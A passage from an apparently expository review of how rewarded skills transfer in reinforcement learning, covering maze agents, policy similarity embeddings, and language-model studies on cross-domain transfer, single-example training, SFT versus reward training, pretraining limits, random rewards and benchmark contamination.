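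Transfer in the model also depends on which object is used for training. Training on a red cross raises the value of a red diamond by 29% as much as it raises the cross's own value, while the figure for training on the diamond and testing on the cross is 42%. The kernel between the two objects is the same in both directions, but the cross has a larger kernel with itself than the diamond does, so training on the cross raises its own value more for the same effect on the other object.

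### How well one similarity predicts behaviour

Brown and Young measured prediction error by KL divergence, so lower values are better. The next table shows the average error in two tests. In the first, they held out each quarter of the training sequences in turn. In the second, they fitted the model only to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two.

| Model | Held-out sequences | Two goals predicted from one |
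|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between different features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last goal only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier training matters, since the model that uses only the last goal has a large error. Order matters much less, since ignoring it barely increases the error on held-out sequences. The full model had an error of 0.151 when fitted to all the data. The lowest possible error for any model that adds up feature values was 0.125, so latent policy gradients achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over assigning equal probabilities.

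The share of correctly predicted preferences is less impressive. The model identified the more frequently reached object in 87.71% of cases when episodes that ended at neither object were included, but in only 79.03% when they were excluded. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with the 89.73% for the individual scores, which also covered only the choice between two objects. Both of the model's figures come from data it was fitted to.

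The matrix SSᵀ also shows how similarly these networks treat different objects. Its diagonal gives each feature's strength: 8.9 for cross, about 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. The other entries give the similarities between features, which are harder to guess from looking at the objects. The filled diamond has a similarity of 1.28 with the filled circle but almost exactly zero with the hollow diamond, which has a similarity of 0.73 with the ring. Similarity in these networks seems to depend more on whether a shape is filled than on its outline, perhaps because each object is only 16 pixels wide.

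These results support the middle claim, that a measurable similarity predicts transfer, but Brown and Young inferred the similarity from other agents' choices and did not measure it inside the networks. The argument is not circular, because it was tested on unseen training sequences, but the test cannot show what produced the similarity.

The case for the strong claim is weaker. A constant similarity did well across two stages of reward training, as the strong claim would predict, but all 298 agents used the same convolutional design (a version of Nature-CNN) and the same learning algorithm (PPO). Their preference for shape might come from the convolutional layers, the way the mazes encode colour or something in PPO. Each agent also had only one random seed, although averaging over many similar training sequences partly makes up for this. Langosco and colleagues' agent also learned from images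 of mazes with PPO but preferred colour, so evidently not all such agents prefer shape.

Researchers could find out what the architecture contributes by repeating the experiment with several architectures and comparing the fitted matrices. Of the studies above, Song and colleagues' comparison of 16 networks comes closest to this. But it measured reward on new levels, and two networks that earn the same reward could still rely on different cues.

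### Training a chosen similarity into the network

Another way to test the explanation is to change the similarity and see whether transfer changes with it. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) did this in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple game in which a block moves right and must jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle to clear it. The obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. The agent trained on 18 of them and was tested on the other 268.

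The researchers considered two states similar if the best actions agree both now and later. When each action has a definite result, their distance is

d(x, y) = D(x, y) + γ · d(x⁺, y⁺).

D(x, y) is 0 if the best actions in states x and y agree and 1 if they differ. x⁺ and y⁺ are the states that follow x and y, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Two states that are both three steps before the jump have a distance of zero, wherever the obstacle is and however high the floor. If one state is two steps before the jump and the other is three, the best actions agree for two steps and then differ for two. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 0.9² + 0.9³, or about 1.54.

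While the agent learned the task, an extra objective pulled the network's representations of matching states together and pushed those of other states apart. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting representations policy similarity embeddings. They compared this method with standard regularisation, and also combined it with a technique that randomly alters the images' colours and textures. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over 100 runs. In the "wide" arrangement, the training tasks were spread out so that most test tasks lay between them, while in the "narrow" one many test tasks lay outside the training range.

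| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Altered images | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Altered images and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Policy similarity alone did not help in the narrow arrangement. Even with altered images, agents trained in that arrangement succeeded only on tasks close to the training ones. A good similarity measure on the training tasks is of little use if the network cannot extend it to new images.

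The most informative comparison used a badly chosen similarity. It kept the additional objective and the altered images but treated states as similar if they led to similar rewards. This matched states at the same distance from the start, which need different actions when the obstacles are in different places. Performance in the wide arrangement fell from 87.0% to 23.1%, well below the 50.7% for altered images alone. The network design and the training tasks were the same, so the imposed similarity must have caused the difference, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and transfer. The result also shows that a training objective can change similarity enough to help or harm transfer, so architecture alone doesn't determine it.

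A cue that is irrelevant in one task can be essential in another. In a variant of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Altering the images' colours, which had helped a lot before, now made the agent worse at unseen red tasks because it taught the network to ignore the difference between red and green. Policy similarity still helped because it separates states that need different actions.

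The agents in the jumping game learned by imitating the best actions, not from rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also tested reward-trained agents, which controlled simulated bodies while a distracting video played in the background. The researchers trained these agents with two videos and tested them with 30 others. They compared training with and without policy similarity twice, once with agents that started from random weights and once with agents that started from the same partly trained policies. In the second comparison, policy similarity raised the average score from 709 to 829 for a walking figure and from 219 to 282 for a running one, but the gains on two of the six tasks were within the margin of error. These tests did not include a badly chosen similarity, so the evidence that a bad choice can damage transfer comes only from the imitation experiments.

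## How far do rewarded skills transfer in language models?

A language model learns about many fields before reward training begins, so researchers can test it on fields that the rewards did not cover, such as law after training on mathematics. They can also test it on new problems of the trained kind or on another topic in the same field. If transfer depends on how similar the subjects are, the gains should shrink as the test subject gets further from the trained one. This is a simple version of the middle claim, with subject matter as the measure of similarity, and the evidence for it is mixed.

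### From one kind of puzzle to another

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs, grouped into categories such as algebra, logic and games. Each program generates endless puzzles of one kind and checks the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several kinds of puzzle from one category, then tested it on another kind from the same category. Scores rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic puzzles, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had only 50 problems, run three times, so the two-point rise in cognition is about one more correct answer per run and could easily be chance.

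They then trained separate copies on one category each and tested them on others. The table shows the percentage scores, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithmic puzzles | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithmic puzzles | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
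| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Grid patterns (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Some of these gains are larger than those within a category, but the two sets of tests had different starting scores, so we can't compare them directly. The oddest gain was 21.8 points in algebra from training on games, even though the model's progress on the games stalled early. One possible reason is the format of the answers. The training reward included up to 0.2 for laying out the answer properly, compared with 1.0 for getting it right, and the model learned the layout first. The test scores count only correct answers, but a correct answer gets no credit if the checker can't find it. So a model that learned from games how to present an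 answer could score higher in algebra without getting better at the subject.

The starting model also matters. After training on mathematical puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of the same size from Meta, rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, although it trained for 800 steps instead of 600.

### From one field to another

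Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published reward-trained models with the same models before that training. They chose models whose developers had disclosed the training data, which excluded the leading commercial ones. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, a mixture of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

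On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. But these averages are a poor guide to any particular model, since eight of the 18 models got worse in the fields they had trained on and six improved elsewhere. Results varied widely even within one family of models trained for programming by the same method. The 3-billion-parameter version lost 6.3 points in programming and gained 2.6 elsewhere. The 7-billion version gained 30.1 points in programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion version gained about 25 points in both.

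Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one field. The copy trained on mathematics got better at mathematics and programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. These results fit the theory that skills transfer between similar fields, since mathematics and programming both involve exact, step-by-step reasoning.

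The third copy's results are harder to explain. After training on knowledge-intensive questions, it improved in mathematics but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that such questions require the skills needed for structured problems and others too, but are too varied for training on some to improve performance on the rest. The decline may also mean that "knowledge-intensive reasoning" is too loose a category, because the copy was trained on a general collection of questions and tested on medicine, law and finance.

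The researchers repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other fields. The first model had gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other fields. Because the gap between trained and untrained fields was about five points for both models, they conclude that the limited transfer comes from reward training and not from the starting model. But training made the first model worse in other fields and made Llama better, and that difference matters more to a developer than the size of the gap.

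### Where a model trains and what earns the reward

Comparisons between published models usually change both the prompts and the way answers are scored. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time from competition mathematics, web questions across many fields, or everyday chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which automatically checks the final answer, or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores the whole response.

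The table shows results on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests). The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to another model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
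| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Chat training transferred to mathematics much more fully than mathematics training transferred to chat. Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, 93% of the gain from training on mathematics with a verifier, although its reward never used known answers. Mathematics training raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 25.6 points, a large gain but only 45% of that from chat training. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and a second judge model gave lower scores but ranked the training methods in the same order.

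Neither the prompts nor the reward model alone explains the conversational gains. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.7 points for web questions. Training can reinforce only the answers that the model samples, and answers to a competition problem differ mostly in whether they are right. Yin and colleagues also point out that a reward model may give good reasoning higher scores. If so, chat training rewarded correctness too, and its effect on mathematics is less surprising.

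The gains in mathematics seem to come from better reasoning rather than better formatting. On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%. Before training, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting. These figures do not show whether the much larger gain in programming had the same cause.

With only 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the training steps, the model reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, but only 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The model is unlikely to have learned to program from a thousand chat requests, so it probably had most of this ability before this training.

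### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one geometry problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

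Most of the follow-up experiments used a different problem, about the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Training on it raised the MATH500 score to 72.8%, although the model could already do all but the last step with high probability and the answer listed as correct was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). The subject of the training problem poorly predicted which subjects improved. The model solved 66.1% of number theory questions after training on one number theory problem, compared with 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem.

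The model also practised much more than "one problem" suggests. It sampled 1,024 answers in each step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. The kernel compares whole contexts, including half-finished answers, so these attempts amount to many different training inputs.

Several comparisons suggest that most of the improvement came from releasing an existing ability:

- A reward for any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised MATH500 to 65.4%. That is 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained with the sail problem, or 80%, without any reward for being correct.
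- Twenty steps of training with no reward at all, only a term that makes outputs more varied, raised it to 63.4%.
- Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised it to 59.0% without changing any weights.
- The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 73.4% and reached only 74.6% after training on the problem.

Before training, the model put its final answer in the required box only about 60% of the time, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. When a second model graded these initial answers without regard to the box, it marked only 35.8% correct. The model had therefore often failed to reach a correct answer, rather than reaching one and writing it outside the box, and much of what it learned in training was to finish its responses properly.

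The remaining 7.4 points are better evidence of transfer. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last and hardest step, the cube root of 2,048, the model trained on it scored only 65.4%, the same as with the format reward. The full problem may have helped more because it takes more steps to solve, which gives the model more ways to vary its working. Later in training, the model also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on test problems. It had sometimes done this before, so the reward could have made an existing habit more common without teaching a new method.

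Test accuracy kept rising long after the model had mastered its training problem. With the geometry problem, average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the end, the model's answers to its training problem mixed correct working with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained clear. Because only the accuracy gain transferred to the test problems, a single measure of how similar two problems are could not have predicted both results.

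*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to physics, chemistry and biology. It reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved performance in all three, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. The answer format could again explain part of the improvement.

### Does reward training transfer better than imitation?

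*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, early 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to make 24 using arithmetic on the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows accuracy under the new rules for the text versions of both tasks.

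| Task | Before | After reward training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

The supervised model scored 1.3% on navigation, probably because it kept giving answers in the old form. That is a serious failure to generalise, but a failure of output habits more than of spatial reasoning. Reward training also did not fully replace SFT, because the researchers first needed a round of SFT to make the model's output format stable.

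In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested how well the training transferred to other fields. For SFT, the model imitated correct solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had produced with or without extended reasoning. The next table shows average scores for each group of four benchmarks. "Other reasoning" includes science and programming, and "other tasks" includes conversation and following instructions.

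| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, extended reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no extended reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reward training | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because the published average of 60.0 for reward training on other reasoning does not match those scores. The two methods differed most on the other tasks, where SFT lowered scores severely and reward training raised them modestly. On instruction following, for example, the original model scored 69.2%, the reward-trained model 70.0% and the two SFT models about 42%.

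Later work has weakened the general conclusion that reward training generalises and SFT does not. Hu and colleagues found that 12 of their 18 reward-trained models got worse outside the fields they were trained in. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the gap in vision-language models as a data problem and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it. It also cites evidence that imitating a stronger model can work better than reward training for teaching small models to reason.

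### Whose answers the model learns from

The two comparisons above changed more than the training method. The supervised models imitated solutions supplied from outside, while the reward-trained models learned from their own. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The REINFORCE update for a batch of sampled answers is then

Σ rᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) = Σ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) over the correct answers only.

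The right-hand side is also the update for SFT on those correct answers. Reward-training algorithms usually subtract an average reward, so wrong answers also affect the update, but this does not change its average direction. On average, a single step of basic reward training is therefore equivalent to imitating the model's own correct answers. Any advantage over ordinary SFT must come from using the model's own answers, from sampling new ones after each update, or from additions such as a penalty for departing from the original model.

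Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment gives a rough idea of how much the source of the training solutions matters. On the older task of locating objects, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the reward-trained copy's solutions instead of GPT-4o's closed 73% of the gap between SFT and reward training. But the experiment measured how much one small model forgot an old skill, and how a new skill spreads could depend on other things.

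To separate the effects of using a model's own answers, resampling them during training, and penalising wrong ones, researchers could train three copies of the model. The first would train on its own correct answers, all sampled before training, and the second on correct answers sampled again after every update. The third would receive ordinary reward training, including penalties for wrong answers. If the first copy's skills transferred as well as the third's, using the model's own answers would be enough. If only the second copy matched the third, fresh sampling would be essential.

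### Looking for the features responsible

Huan and colleagues attribute the damage from SFT to a larger drift in the model's internal activations. In mathematics, the average drift was 8.5 after reward training and 19.2 after SFT with extended reasoning. On the other tasks, the drift was nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2), but the reward-trained model scored 53.2 and the SFT model 21.1. The overall amount of drift cannot explain the difference in scores, so which features change must matter.

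Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for those features in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data with each method, then compared the trained models using a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that maps the activations of several models onto one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features were equally important before and after training. SFT introduced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, mostly early in training. Reward training introduced few, but the most prominent ones kept changing until near the end.

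The researchers then collected questions from five non-mathematical benchmarks that the original model got wrong and the reward-trained one got right. For each benchmark, they selected the features that were much more active in the reward-trained model on these questions. Fifty features were selected for all five benchmarks in the smaller model, and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the reward-trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the collected questions. Turning them up in the original models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions.

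These interventions show that the features influence the answers, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. On the selected questions, the original model starts at 0% and the reward-trained one at 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the first score and lower the second. Random guessing on questions with four options would raise the original model's score to 25%. The 12.5% on OpenBookQA is below that level and the 55.6% on SciQ is well above it. The evidence for these particular features therefore depends on how much more changing them affects the scores than changing the same number of randomly chosen features.

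If the features hold up, they would support the view that reward training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has. Shi and colleagues draw this conclusion because the original models could answer many of the questions once the features were amplified.

### What a higher score can show

Higher scores in the same study may not always reflect transferred skills. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five options, so it did no better than guessing. After reward training on mathematics, it scored 50.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 77.6% to 76.1%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the smaller model common sense, and it may just have become better at giving an answer that the test could score.

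Scores below the level of guessing are even harder to interpret. In *Breaking Barriers*, a model trained on financial questions fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark whose standard answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing in the right format would have scored far higher than the model did before or after training, so we can infer almost nothing about its medical knowledge from the drop.

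Summary measures can also be misleading. Huan and colleagues divide a model's average relative gain in other fields by its relative gain in mathematics. On other reasoning tasks, this index is 79.6% for the reward-trained model and 741.5% for the SFT model without extended reasoning, although the SFT model had lower scores. That model had hardly improved in mathematics, so the divisor was small. Its score on one planning benchmark had also risen from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of nearly 550%.

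Even a real improvement in accuracy may reflect greater reliability instead of new ability. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its accuracy is 10%, but its pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, is about 97%. Reward training could raise its accuracy to 50% without enabling it to solve any new problems. Yin and colleagues tested for this on 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Models trained on mathematics, web questions or chat all solved a larger share of problems than the original model for every number of attempts up to 32, so greater reliability on problems the original could solve within 32 attempts doesn't fully explain their gains.

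The format reward used by Wang and colleagues would be a useful control for transfer studies. Researchers could train one copy of a model for correct answers and another only for readable answers, using the same prompts, and count only the first copy's lead over the second on the new task as transfer. For Stojanovski and colleagues' model, this comparison would show how much of the 21.8-point gain in algebra came from learning to solve games.

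## How much does pretraining decide what reward training can spread?

Many of the gains in the previous section seem to come from abilities the models had before reward training. Pretraining could limit transfer because it determines which behaviours a model can produce, and reward can strengthen only those. It may also determine which inputs the network treats as similar, and therefore where a rewarded behaviour spreads. These two effects are hard to separate in public models because researchers rarely know exactly what data the models were pretrained on, so some researchers have pretrained their own.

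### Models with a known history

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then put it into words using one of three settings: animals in zoos, schools in cities or films at festivals. A school problem might give the number of high schools in one city, relate it to the numbers in two other cities, and ask for the total. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and could vary it separately from the setting because the same calculation can appear in any of the three.

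They then used GRPO on about 200,000 problems. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so a lucky guess earned no credit. The main measure was pass@128, which allows 128 attempts at each problem.

### An unfamiliar setting

In the main experiment on exposure, pretraining consisted almost entirely of zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text, and they never had more than two operations. Reward training then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with 2 to 20 operations in both. Models with 0% or 0.1% exposure still failed at school problems after reward training. Models with 1% exposure, which was about 100 million tokens, learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

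Half of the reward-training problems were about schools, so the model could have learned from those rewards directly, without transfer from zoo problems, if it had ever solved a school problem. The average reward did not rise in the runs with little exposure, which suggests that there was almost nothing to reinforce. The network presumably also treated the two settings as largely unrelated, since its skill with zoo problems had not carried over to schools during pretraining, but this experiment can't show how much that kept the zoo rewards from spreading to schools.

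The paper's appendix has a purer test of transfer, in which no school problem earned a reward. The table combines its results with those of the main experiment.

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in reward training | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations | 50% | Failure |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
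| 1%, two operations | 10% | pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

The most informative comparison is between the third and last rows, which both include models rewarded only for zoo problems after nearly identical pretraining on zoos. The model that had read short school problems hardly improved on schools, while the one that had read a tenth as many, but of every length, improved considerably. What the models had learned about schools in pretraining evidently mattered more than how much school text they had read. This fits the strong claim, because the same reward training generalised differently in two networks that differed only in their pretraining.

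The comparison does not prove that the two networks differed in the similarity between zoo and school problems. The model that had read longer school problems probably solved more of them to begin with, which would make the same influence easier to see in its behaviour. Both models had also already been trained on zoo problems of every length, which left less to learn from the rewards. In the third row's runs, the average reward stagnated. Measuring the kernel between zoo and school problems before reward training would help show whether the networks differed.

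### Problems just out of reach

Another experiment varied difficulty instead of setting. Pretraining covered all three settings equally, but only with problems of 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang, Neubig and Yue then trained copies of the model with reward on different ranges of difficulty.

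On problems within the pretraining range, reward training raised accuracy on a single attempt but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any the model had trained on. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked badly, because the model almost never solved one and so had little to learn from. Rewards also stagnated when all the training problems were in the range the model had already mastered.

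The researchers also measured how much more probable correct solutions had become. The improvement shrank smoothly as the number of operations moved away from the trained range, much like the pigeons' responses to unfamiliar colours. But for problems with 15 to 20 operations, training on 11 to 14 helped more than training on 17 to 20. Predicting transfer therefore requires some measure of whether the model could earn rewards on the training problems, as well as their distance from the test problems.

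Pretraining on harder problems made the models better both before and after reward training, but it changed how much reward training helped. When 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the pretraining range, reward training raised pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. The gain was smaller when pretraining covered such problems more thoroughly.

### Reweighting or new skills?

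These results bear on a dispute about whether reward training gives a model new skills or only makes some of its existing behaviour more likely. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly makes existing behaviour more likely. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's summary of that work, reward-trained models beat the originals when each has one attempt, but the lead shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Echo Chamber*, which found, according to *Where RL Breaks* (2026), that models converge towards outputs that pretraining already favoured.

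*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this side with a small test. It sampled the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 64 times on each of 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The original model solved every problem at least once, and its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. The paper also finds that longer training brings a modest real gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

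By contrast, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that reward-trained models learned to apply invented functions in sequences that the original model could not handle. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that very long reward training can make new problems solvable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the new problems in *ProRL* as ones that the original model failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

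The same change in a model can look like reweighting on some problems and like a new skill on others. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.7, independently of the other steps, and reward training raises this to 0.9. The success rate on a problem with n steps then rises from 0.7^n to 0.9^n.

| Steps | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | pass@128, before | pass@128, after |
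|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 34.9% | 97.4% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 100% |

On the ten-step problems, accuracy rises a great deal while pass@128 hardly changes, as Yang Yue and colleagues would expect. On the 20-step problems, pass@128 rises from about 10% to 100%, which looks like a new capability, although the model has only become more reliable at the kinds of step it already knew. Part of the dispute therefore depends on whether one counts skills by the step or by the finished problem.

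The calculation assumes that the model can already feed the result of one step into the next. Yuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that reward training can sometimes teach this. Because Zhang, Neubig and Yue mark every step, their method could help show whether the model already had this ability or learned it from reward training. If pass@128 rose by more than the improvement in single steps predicts, the model would have learned something about combining steps.

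Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two camps mostly studied different problems. Standard mathematics and programming tests cover material common in pretraining, so the original model can already find most of the solutions if given many attempts. The studies that report new skills used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered. In their own experiments, reward training raises pass@128 when pretraining has covered the basic operations but not the full task, and the model occasionally solves some of its training problems. *Where RL Breaks* likewise notes that studies on both sides find that reward training combines only skills the original model already has. This reconciliation is plausible, but its most direct evidence comes from very small models pretrained only on arithmetic problems.

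### Random and wrong rewards

Pretraining can matter so much that a model improves even when the reward is wrong or random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH500, on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong one raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The wrong and random rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

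Rewards for wrong answers can still carry information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to the right one, so a model had to reason mostly correctly to reach them. Random rewards are more puzzling, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average, so a random reward should make an answer more likely as often as it makes it less likely.

The researchers' explanation is clipping, a limit on GRPO's updates. GRPO can use one batch of answers for several updates, but once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction, such as 20%, clipping stops GRPO from pushing it further in that direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping affects it about equally in both directions. A token with a probability of 0.85 can reach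 its lower limit of 0.68 but not its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore stops only the downward pushes, and a token that was already likely tends to become likelier.

One such likely behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, though it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without code 28.0%. If these two rates had stayed the same, the increased use of code would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59.5%, a little under half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems.

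Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly, by making the model begin with a sentence saying it would use Python. This raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but those answers were right less often than its answers without code. Strengthening a habit helps only if pretraining has made it useful, so the same uninformative reward can help one model and harm another.

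### Had the models seen the test?

A simpler explanation is that the Qwen models had memorised the test. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. The MATH500 questions had evidently leaked into its pretraining text.

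To avoid the leak, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Rewarding accuracy steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, and it eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding inaccuracy made performance collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the accurate rewards gave partial credit for close answers while the random ones were all or nothing, but it suggests that memorised answers explain part of the effect. Results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' pretraining, also suggest this. Shao and colleagues found that the weak and meaningless rewards changed accuracy on it by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

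This also weakens some of the evidence in the previous section, because several of those studies tested Qwen models on MATH500. A leak would not explain why chat training improved mathematics in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but some of the improvement could come from better recall of memorised answers.

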